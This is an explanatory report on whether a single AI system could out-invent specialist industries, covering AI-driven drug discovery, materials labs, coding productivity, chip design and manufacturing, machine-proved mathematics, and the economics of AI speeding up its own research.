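As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment that the FDA is due to decide on in early 2027. Even if it is approved, whether it counts as the first AI-discovered drug will be debatable, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and there is no agreed standard for calling a drug AI-discovered.

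### Anthropic's own laboratory

Most of these companies specialise in drugs. Anthropic, which develops the general-purpose model Claude, set up a biology group in spring 2026. Its results are therefore more direct evidence of whether one system could out-invent a specialised industry.

In September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the discovery of a system in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, a partner gene and a row of repeated DNA sequences. The repeats resemble CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

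About 950 AI agents running on Claude searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for this type of enzyme and chose 20 to examine more closely. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports Anthropic's estimate that this would take an expert weeks or months. Human scientists then did all the laboratory experiments. They still don't know what the system does, and independent experts have not reviewed the results.

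The discovery depended on noticing the repeats as well as on the size of the search. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) reports that researchers had published the genome of one of these viruses in 2021 and identified the enzyme, but had not described the repeats or the partner gene. Anthropic later tested seven of its models on the sequences. The four most capable models noticed the repeats in at least 90 percent of attempts when the DNA was in the prompt. One model's rate dropped to 32 percent when the models had to open files and use analysis tools, and in many of those attempts it never read a long enough stretch of DNA to see a repeat.

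Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently completed his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished work described the same repeats. He also said he had shared drafts and analyses of it with Claude through his private account. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes him calling it "essentially the same finding".

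Mestre suggests either that information about his work reached the model through training or, more plausibly in his view, that Anthropic's scientists directed the search more than they have acknowledged. He does not claim that Anthropic deliberately took his work. Scripps News reported that Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment.

If Mestre is right, specialists found the pattern before Claude did, though Claude may still have found it independently. But the biologist Ilya Finkelstein points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, so the work did not test what the system could do without specialists.

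A second discovery, in November 2026, raised a similar question about credit. Claude helped search 15 billion proteins for relatives of the one that forms "vaults", barrel-shaped particles whose function in human cells is unknown, and found candidates in bacteria and viruses. Of the candidates scientists tested, fifteen produced protein that could be purified, and seven of those formed vault-like particles. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) quotes the biochemist Edward Marcotte, who thought the experiments were the real advance because earlier studies had already hinted at the search result. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and now advises the project, found it hard to say how much of the discovery was due to Claude and how much to Anthropic's money.

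Claude has a clearer lead in designing binders, small proteins that latch onto a target. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, two of its models designed binders for 15 targets with little human help. More than 20 percent of the designs worked, compared with the 10 to 15 percent Anthropic considers typical for the field. For one target, 40 percent of a model's designs worked, compared with 3.7 percent for human entrants in an earlier competition, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*. For at least one other target, none worked.

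If these figures hold up, one AI system has beaten specialist teams at one design task, which is the weakest version of the first claim. Two outside companies had to make and test the proteins, a step that still takes weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Even a working binder is only a starting point for developing a drug.

### New crystals and automated laboratories

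Materials researchers do not have to run clinical trials, so AI might speed up their work more than it speeds up drug development. In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its model GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, including about 380,000 that it classed as stable. A crystal is stable in this sense if it would not release energy by breaking up into other known compounds.

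On the same day, a team in Berkeley, California, described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that chooses recipes, mixes and heats powders, and identifies the products with X-rays. The team reported that in 17 days the lab made 41 of the 58 compounds it attempted.

Other scientists soon criticised both results. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's predictions in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many of the predicted compounds were minor variations on known materials. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the A-Lab's data and concluded that it had discovered no new materials.

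The two main problems the critics found were unreliable software for interpreting the X-ray patterns and predictions that ignored disorder. In many real crystals, atoms of different elements share the same positions at random. The simulations gave each element its own fixed position, so a known disordered material could appear on the list as a new ordered one. The critics thought this had happened with about two thirds of the reported successes. An experienced crystallographer would probably have noticed, using specialist skill that the automated system lacked.

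More recent laboratories have reported narrower results. In 2025 a group at North Carolina State University collected at least ten times as much data as earlier methods by measuring chemical reactions continuously instead of waiting for each one to finish. At MIT, a system called CRESt tested more than 900 mixtures over three months, looking for a better fuel-cell catalyst. The best delivered 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. Its developers described CRESt as an assistant to human researchers.

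In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The combined system tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds and cut the cost of producing a protein outside living cells by 40 percent. The experiment involved only one protein, and people still had to prepare and load the chemicals.

These laboratories matter for Amdahl's law because they speed up experiments as well as thinking. But the US government's Materials Genome Initiative estimated in 2011 that a new material takes 10 to 20 years or more to reach the market. If finding the material took 3 years out of 15, finding it instantly would make the whole process only 1.25 times as fast. The rest of the time goes on improving the material, designing products around it, certifying it and building factories.

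### The study MIT disowned

For several months there seemed to be much stronger evidence from inside a company. In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, released a paper about 1,018 scientists at a large American materials firm. He claimed that the firm had introduced an AI tool to different teams at random times, which would have isolated the tool's effect. The tool supposedly led to 44 percent more materials discovered, 39 percent more patent filings and 17 percent more product prototypes.

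In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who had praised the paper, said nobody should rely on its findings.

The paper had appeared to follow AI's effect from new materials to new products, inside a real company and with a sound comparison group. None of the materials results above does this. They show that AI can help find or make a substance, but not how many more products a typical firm develops as a result. Toner-Rodgers's figures, and his claim that the most productive scientists gained the most, should not be used as evidence for or against an effect of AI.

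Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study of research in general, which measured published papers rather than products. It covered papers from 1980 to 2025 and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many as those who did not. The range of topics narrowed by 4.63 percent. The scientists who adopted AI may have been more productive to begin with, so the threefold difference does not measure AI's contribution.

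### Amodei's compressed century

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei predicted that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". By Amdahl's law, this tenfold speed-up would require AI to shorten steps that account for at least 90 percent of the time the process now takes.

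Amodei asks how useful extra intelligence is when other things are scarce, which he calls the marginal returns to intelligence. He lists several limits on what intelligence can solve immediately: the speed of experiments, missing data, the complexity of living things, human rules and the laws of physics. But he expects a sufficiently intelligent system to find ways around many of them over time, for example by designing experiments that reveal more or by replacing animal tests with better ones.

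His best evidence is that a few discoveries have driven much of the progress in biology, and that scientists could have made some of them much earlier. Researchers first noticed the CRISPR repeats in 1987 but didn't turn the system into a gene-editing tool until 2012. A million capable AI researchers might have done so much sooner. Claude's enzyme search offers modest support, since it found a pattern that the 2021 genome paper missed.

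Amodei also argues that trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work. Standard sample-size calculations support this. In a typical trial with two equal groups, a 5 percent risk of a false positive and a 90 percent chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs about 21 × (σ/δ)² patients, where δ is the drug's average benefit and σ is how much patients normally vary. That is about 336 patients per group if the benefit is a quarter of σ, and 84 if it is half. A drug that works twice as well therefore needs a quarter as many patients, which makes recruitment much faster.

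A stronger drug doesn't shorten every part of testing, though. Doctors still have to follow patients for a year to learn whether a benefit lasts that long. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that strikes one patient in 1,000, a company must treat about 3,000 people, however well the drug works.

The Covid-19 vaccines show how much institutions can change when they have to. Pfizer and BioNTech went from the virus's genome to emergency authorisation in under a year, including a trial with more than 40,000 participants. Companies expanded production before they knew the trial results, and regulators reviewed data as it came in. But the virus was also spreading so fast that, within months, enough participants had been infected to compare the vaccine and placebo groups. A trial of a drug for a slow disease such as Alzheimer's would not have that advantage.

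Abolishing official review alone would make development only about 1.08 times as fast, because review takes about one of the 12.8 years. Most of the delay comes from collecting the evidence that regulators want. BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight* reports that the FDA rejected the cancer drug ivonescimab in November 2026 because its trial had not shown that patients lived longer. Looser rules would have got the drug to patients sooner, but they would not have settled whether it helped them.

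Unwritten laboratory skill is another obstacle. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* argues that AI may have to learn it through practical work. An AI system could hire people who have these skills, as Anthropic has done, but then the number of experiments can grow only as fast as its staff. Robots might eventually remove that limit, but Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that current robots are not close to handling the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost instinctively.

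Amodei's prediction is therefore more plausible for discoveries about how the body works than for approved medicines. On present evidence, faster drug design makes development about 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. Even a two- or threefold speed-up would require major changes in how companies run trials, and a tenfold speed-up would probably need computer models good enough to replace much of the testing on people. Michael Levitt, who won a Nobel Prize for computer models of molecules, says good models of patients do not exist yet.

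### Inside the industry or instead of it?

So far AI has mostly worked inside the drug industry. Insilico earned $106.3 million in the first half of 2026, mostly by licensing drugs to established companies and collaborating with them. Ren says buyers of an existing drug candidate "don't care whether it was made using AI or by people". Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, has raised at least $7.7 billion but has not yet tested a drug in people.

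Anthropic's laboratory comes closer to a single system competing with specialists, because the AI's developer directs the work. Under the earlier rule, Claude and Anthropic would share credit for the binders, and also for the enzyme system if its discovery was independent. Neither is a product in use yet, and products in use are the fair measure of whether an AI has out-invented an industry.

By that measure, AI is still far from matching the industry. IQVIA counted 79 new active substances that reached patients worldwide in a single year. If 7.9 percent of drugs entering Phase I succeed, a developer would have to start about 1,000 each year to match that. It would need about 440 if its drugs passed the first two phases as often as AI-designed ones have so far. At the lower estimate of $879 million per approved drug, matching the industry would cost around $69 billion a year, although cheaper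 discovery and fewer failures would reduce this.

An AI developer could run drug trials without building hospitals by paying contract research companies, as drug firms already do. Its AI could then replace many of the industry's chemists while still depending on its doctors, factories and patients.

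## How does AI compare with specialists in software, chips and mathematics?

Unlike drug developers, programmers can test their work within seconds, and mathematicians can have a computer check every step of a proof. When checking is this easy, an AI system can learn by trial and error without a laboratory. The claim that AI can out-invent specialists is therefore strongest in software, chip design and mathematics.

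### Why cheap checking helps so much

Suppose an AI system solves a certain kind of problem in 1 percent of its attempts. If a computer can recognise a correct answer, the system can keep trying until it finds one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 95 percent after about 300. An expert who spent an hour checking each attempt would need nearly two months of full-time work to check that many.

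The checker has to be very reliable, though. If 100 of 10,000 attempts are correct, and the checker accepts all of those plus 5 percent of the wrong ones, it will pass 100 correct answers and 495 wrong ones, and someone will still have to sort through them.

Mathematicians have the best way to check results, because they can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step. SiliconANGLE (2026) explains that Lean gives a yes-or-no verdict, so nobody has to trust the AI model that wrote the proof. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Software tests are weaker because they cover only the situations that somebody thought of. Chip designers can simulate a circuit before making it, but the results are reliable only if the simulation models the factory accurately.

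With cheap checks, developers can also train a model by rewarding it for every proof that passes, without paying experts to grade the proofs. e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* adds that verified proofs make good training material because they lack the errors common in AI-written text.

### More code, but not many more products

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* studied 802 developers at a company that had set a target of doubling their output. The developers reached 2.09 times their earlier number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they are added.

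Developers can meet such a target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found little sign of this. The number of lines changed grew faster than the number of pull requests. Output rose when each developer started using AI, not when the company announced the target, and took about nine months of use to double. At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, the estimated increase was 1.8 times for all pull requests, 2.1 times for new features and 2.6 times for bug fixes. Some of the extra fixes may have repaired mistakes that AI had introduced. Developers also worked about one more day a month, a rise of only 8 percent.

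The study stops at the pull request, well before anyone uses the result. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows the effect further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete a programmer's lines raised the number of commits, the saved changes that make up a project's history, by 40 percent. Adding agents that edit code alongside the programmer brought the gain to 140 percent, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180 percent.

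Most of that gain did not reach users. According to MIT Sloan, the 180 percent increase in coding led to only 50 percent more projects and 30 percent more releases. More new apps appeared in the main app stores, but downloads and user reviews didn't rise to match. The gap is even clearer for lines of code, which AI produces most easily. IT Brew reports that agents working alongside programmers raised lines of code by 741 percent, pull requests by 65 percent and releases by 20 percent.

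Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human steps in production. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two have equal weight, the standard formula is:

output = (0.5 × A⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is AI effort and H is human effort, both starting at 1. If A rises to 2.8 while H stays the same, output rises by 24 percent. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26 percent. The equal weights are an assumption, but the result is close to the 30 percent rise in releases.

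Reviewing code is one of those human steps. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79 percent of the accepted pull requests that a person wrote with AI had received no review or comment from anyone else. Skipping review gets code out faster but leaves the tests to catch the mistakes.

Companies that develop AI seem to review more code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, where at least 17 percent of pull requests eventually showed traces of AI. Colleagues reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests without such traces, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with them. The gap disappeared when the paper weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific users may account for it. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on all kinds of code.

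But faster review would not increase demand for apps. People have limited time for new ones, and a developer who can build an app in a weekend may build something few people want. The app-store figures exclude software that companies write for their own use, where the benefits could be larger. Older data show a much smaller effect, even on coding. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States but had raised programmers' quarterly output by only 3.6 percent.

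The developers of Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, used Claude to translate it from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. The goal was unusually clear because the new version had to do what the old one did, and a large set of existing tests could show where the two differed. Someone inventing a new product has no old version to match and no existing tests. Anthropic owns Bun and makes Claude, so an ordinary company might not get the same result.

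People chose what to build in all these cases, so under this report's rule for assigning credit, the software industry made these gains using AI as a new tool. By that rule, no AI system has yet out-invented the industry.

### Designing a chip

Chip designers turn a description of what a chip should do into a layout of its transistors and wires, which a factory then uses to make the chip. AI has made progress mainly in design, because software can score a layout for speed, power use and size.

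The best-known attempt led to a long dispute. In 2021 Google researchers led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie reported in *Nature* that an AI system, later named AlphaChip, could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours. They judged its layouts at least as good as those of human experts, who they said could need months.

In 2023 Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and found that older optimisation techniques and a commercial tool often outperformed it. Google replied that they had used too little computing power and had not first trained the system on other chips. *Nature* reviewed the original paper and let it stand with an addendum in 2024. Google says it has used AlphaChip in several generations of its own AI chips. This is good evidence that the system is useful, but outsiders can't repeat the comparison on Google's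 confidential designs. It is still unclear how far AlphaChip outperforms the best conventional tools.

Google has given clearer figures for AlphaEvolve, a system it announced in 2025. Its language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to computers, which recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing capacity. It also made a key calculation in training Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster, which cut total training time by 1 percent.

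AlphaEvolve also found unnecessary parts in an arithmetic circuit, and Google planned to leave them out of a future chip after its engineers had checked the change. These savings are worth a lot of money to a company of Google's size, but AlphaEvolve's gains are small compared with the chip industry's past progress. For decades the industry doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, or roughly 40 percent growth a year.

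In 2026 the start-up Verkor reported that its AI agent had turned a 219-word specification into the full layout of a small processor in 12 hours. In simulation, the processor ran at 1.48 gigahertz. Nobody could manufacture that layout, because Verkor used a design kit that universities created for teaching and research, which doesn't correspond to any real factory. Engineers have been designing processors this simple for many years. The agent may have been much faster than a human team, but this result doesn't show that it can design a better chip than Nvidia or Apple.

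### Making a chip

An advanced chip passes through more than a thousand manufacturing steps over about three months. Small differences in the reliability of each step greatly change how many chips work. If each of 1,000 steps succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, only 37 percent of chips work, compared with 90 percent if each step succeeds 99.99 percent of the time.

Getting from the first figure to the second takes what engineers call process knowledge. This includes the right temperature, gas flow and timing for each machine, how to correct a machine that drifts as its parts wear, and which of the thousand steps a pattern of faults points to. Engineers learn most of this by running silicon wafers through the factory and tracing what went wrong. Chipmakers keep much of it secret or never write it down.

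Being good at designing chips doesn't provide this knowledge. Nvidia designs the leading AI chips but owns no chip factory and depends mainly on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them. Even an experienced manufacturer can fall behind. Intel had made the world's most advanced chips for decades, but its 10-nanometre process reached mass production about three years late.

An AI system could learn a lot from a factory's records if the owner shared them, and chipmakers already use machine learning to spot defects. Better analysis would let engineers learn more from each experiment. But if a full test takes three months, they can run only about four in a row each year, whereas Lean can check many thousands of proofs in that time. An AI developer that wanted to out-invent TSMC would need a factory, skilled staff and equipment from TSMC's suppliers.

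### A fair test in mathematics

AI has advanced very fast in mathematics, where there is nothing to manufacture. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found existing solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, had not known about those solutions.

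Less than a year later, in August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new solutions from its Astra model, with proofs written in Lean. But eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems the model had failed to solve. Without that number, the list of successes is weak evidence of the model's ability.

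*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI models on 68 mathematics problems chosen in advance. Bloom picked them from among the hardest and most interesting of the 652 problems then open on his website. He included only problems for which a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. A separate program accepts an answer only if it is a valid Lean proof or disproof of the exact original statement.

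GPT-6 Astra solved only 2 of the 68 problems, though each would have been a respectable achievement for a professional mathematician. That score soon went out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks the test, lists 17 of the problems as solved by 29 October, counting solutions from anyone and on any budget. Many of them came from a single release by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

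On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, mostly written by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of results in fields from geometry to computer science. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that 63 percent of the problems are fully solved and that the model solved special cases of another 27 percent.

This time OpenAI disclosed the number of attempts. It gave the model about 4,000 problems, and about 9 percent led to a published result. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that this much computing costs $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the full cost would be nearer $1,000 to $11,000 per result, still far less than a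 mathematician's yearly salary.

Other mathematicians have confirmed only part of this work. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported that about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof. The remaining results, more than 200, rest on ordinary written arguments. When Leech and colleagues wrote in October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

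OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. A sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the other two, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The company also revised 14 others. Those 17 are 2.4 percent of the manuscripts and reflect only the errors found so far. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs without Lean verification contain errors, possibly serious ones.

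The manuscripts are also hard to read. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, described a senior colleague who tried to read a paper about one of his favourite problems. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes him as saying that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin".

### The famous problems

The strongest results concern the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In September OpenAI announced a solution to one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Next Web reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, mathematicians who were studying related problems, accused OpenAI of using their ideas. OpenAI denied this.

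The Navier–Stokes proof also shows what can go wrong even when the checker is reliable. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs, in which case Lean has checked one while people have been trying to understand the other.

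In October OpenAI announced progress on a second Millennium problem, which concerns the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on 10 November five outside physicists accepted OpenAI's Lean proof that the theory is mathematically sound. They acknowledged that they did not fully understand the accompanying 1,147-page argument. The second half of the problem is still open. The proof builds on work by Tadeusz Balaban in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten believes that ten researchers like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. This is good evidence of what many capable AI researchers could do when people already have a promising plan but too few experts to carry it out.

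Then, on 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. His Lean proof was 17 million lines long. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof in about a day. They used several independent checkers, which makes an undetected software fault unlikely. Datta's *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (2026) says one team has since compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines.

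IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose a promising approach and Claude then made technical advances beyond his own command of the subject. The Clay Institute has not decided whether he should receive the prize. Under the rule used here, Anthropic and its system get the credit because an Anthropic employee directed the work.

### Has AI overtaken mathematicians?

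The mathematician Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember the proof as the moment AI overtook humans in arguably their hardest mental work. His case is strong when the work is solving well-defined problems. Generations of mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis. The Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin found that OpenAI's October release had solved 16 problems he had worked on for years.

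Ana Caraiani, a professor at Imperial College London, nevertheless calls the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people created. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford told Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, that the proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, one of OpenAI's October results, uses many ideas that people had already toyed with. Human mathematicians also use earlier work, so doing so doesn't disqualify an AI, but it means these results can't show how well AI would do without a constant supply of human theories.

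Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking, and it is unclear how much of this AI can do. Several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the more specialised questions in the October release, and suspect the model generated them. OpenAI did not comment.

In pure mathematics, the nearest thing to a product in use is a proof that others build on, and this has begun to happen with AI's work. 72news.ru (2026), summarising a *Financial Times* report, says that OpenAI's claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, simplified the work of the number theorist Dongryul Kim. But the proof was still unchecked, and Kim did not know whether anyone understood it. If it is wrong, any results that depend on it will need another proof.

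No single system is far ahead of the others either, and OpenAI and Anthropic each have results that the other lacks. OpenAI published its result on a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis on 6 October, and Anthropic's system proved the full version just over six weeks later.

### Better than whom, and at which step?

The table compares AI with specialists at separate steps.

| Field and step | How AI compares with specialists | What still holds it back |
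|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Much faster than an individual; can match a team when the task is exact and easy to test | Review, choice of product, demand |
| Developing useful software | A tool inside the industry, with modest gains in releases | Most of the work outside coding |
| Arranging blocks on a chip | As good as an expert team, by Google's account; the margin over other software is disputed | Confidential designs that outsiders can't test |
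| Designing a leading chip | No good evidence that AI matches a specialist firm working alone | Complex designs that must work in a real factory |
| Manufacturing chips | Helps specialists analyse data, but can't replace them | Process knowledge, equipment and slow experiments |
| Solving defined mathematical problems | Better than individuals and teams; on a few famous problems, better than the whole field had managed | Many failed attempts and unchecked proofs |
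| Explaining results and choosing questions | No clear evidence that AI is better than good mathematicians | Proofs that people can't yet follow |

Mathematics therefore provides the best evidence so far for the first claim, but only for solving problems that someone has already stated. Software and chips matter far more to the economy, and in both, AI has improved some steps much more than the finished product.

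## Can AI speed up its own development enough to pull away?

AI research has much in common with software and mathematics, because a developer can often test a new training method by running it and reading the score. But a company that builds an AI that is better at research can use it to develop the next AI and then much else, whereas inventing a better battery doesn't make a company better at inventing medicines. If one system ever out-invents many industries, its lead will probably start in AI research.

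In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it is handing over a growing share of AI development to AI. It added that no system can yet design and build its successor alone, and that this outcome is not inevitable.

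### When progress sustains itself

Good's conclusion doesn't follow automatically, because improvements also become harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when the gains would outweigh this difficulty.

The proposed loop starts with research effort, which combines people, AI researchers and computer experiments. More effort produces better algorithms, so a developer needs less computing power to train a model of a given ability. The same chips can then produce better models, which add to research effort.

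The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another. Acceleration is self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or training computing. This happens if:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort each roughly tripled every year, which makes the return about 1. This figure already allows for ideas getting harder to find, as semi-endogenous growth models do.

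The Epoch Capabilities Index measures how capable an AI model is. A 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. If a model that scores one point higher raises research effort by 15 percent, algorithmic efficiency eventually improves by about 15 percent too. That adds roughly one more point, so the loop sustains itself. If one point raises research effort by less than 15 percent, each round adds less than the one before.

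Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 differ by one point, so switching from the first to the second would have to make Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A gain of about 9 percent per point compounds to a fourfold gain over 16 points (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4).

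A loop of that strength would fade, but it would still more than double the benefit of the original improvement. One extra point would lead to about 0.6 of another, then about 0.35 more, and so on. These later rounds would add about 1.4 points to the original one.

### How rough the two numbers are

The 15 percent threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, and published estimates of that rate vary widely. The table shows the formula's results for several of them, assuming that research effort triples every year.

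| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Initial training of small models | 42 percent |
| 2.5 times | Initial training of the largest models | 18 percent |
| 3 times | Initial training, the figure Cunningham and colleagues use | 15 percent |
| 10 times | All stages of development | 7 percent |

A gain of 9 percent a point would already be enough under the highest estimate, but far too little under the lowest. Research effort may be growing faster than it used to. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If progress takes more effort than the table assumes, the threshold is higher.

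The 9 percent is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their fourfold gain. In a survey by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, technical workers' median estimates were that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and 3 times as fast. A twofold gain over 16 points would be about 4 percent a point. People's own work is also only part of research effort. If it accounts for a third, making it four times as productive raises total research effort by a factor of 1.6, or about 3 percent a point.

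But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which hardly helped them. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger. That is a reasonable best guess, though the data are too poor to rule out a much weaker loop or one that is already self-sustaining.

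### Would a shortage of chips stop it?

AI systems that do research need chips both to run and to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training of its models. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour, or how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is 0.5 and the two have equal weight, even unlimited AI labour can at most double research output while computing stays fixed. If it is above one, output has no such limit.

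Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how readily labour can replace computing in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline calculation, they found that labour can readily replace computing. They then allowed for the growing size of the leading models, since realistic experiments on bigger models need more chips. In this second calculation, they found that labour and computing are complements, so a shortage of chips would hold back research however many AI researchers there were.

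In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) consider a case in between, where the elasticity is one and computing accounts for about two thirds of research effort. Doubling the number of researchers then raises effort by only 26 percent. They estimate that this cuts the return to software research roughly threefold, to below the level needed for a runaway.

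In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls the shortage of computing power one of the strongest objections to such a runaway. But in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, he and Daniel Eth argue that there are plausible ways around it. With more efficient algorithms, experiments also need less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them.

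The formula is also unreliable when extended far beyond the data. A hypothetical company has all of today's chips but only one researcher, who thinks slowly. Fitted to that company with an elasticity of 0.5 and, again, equal weights, the formula would imply that hiring a thousand more people could at most double its output. This is clearly wrong, and the formula could be just as misleading about what millions of AI researchers could do with today's chips.

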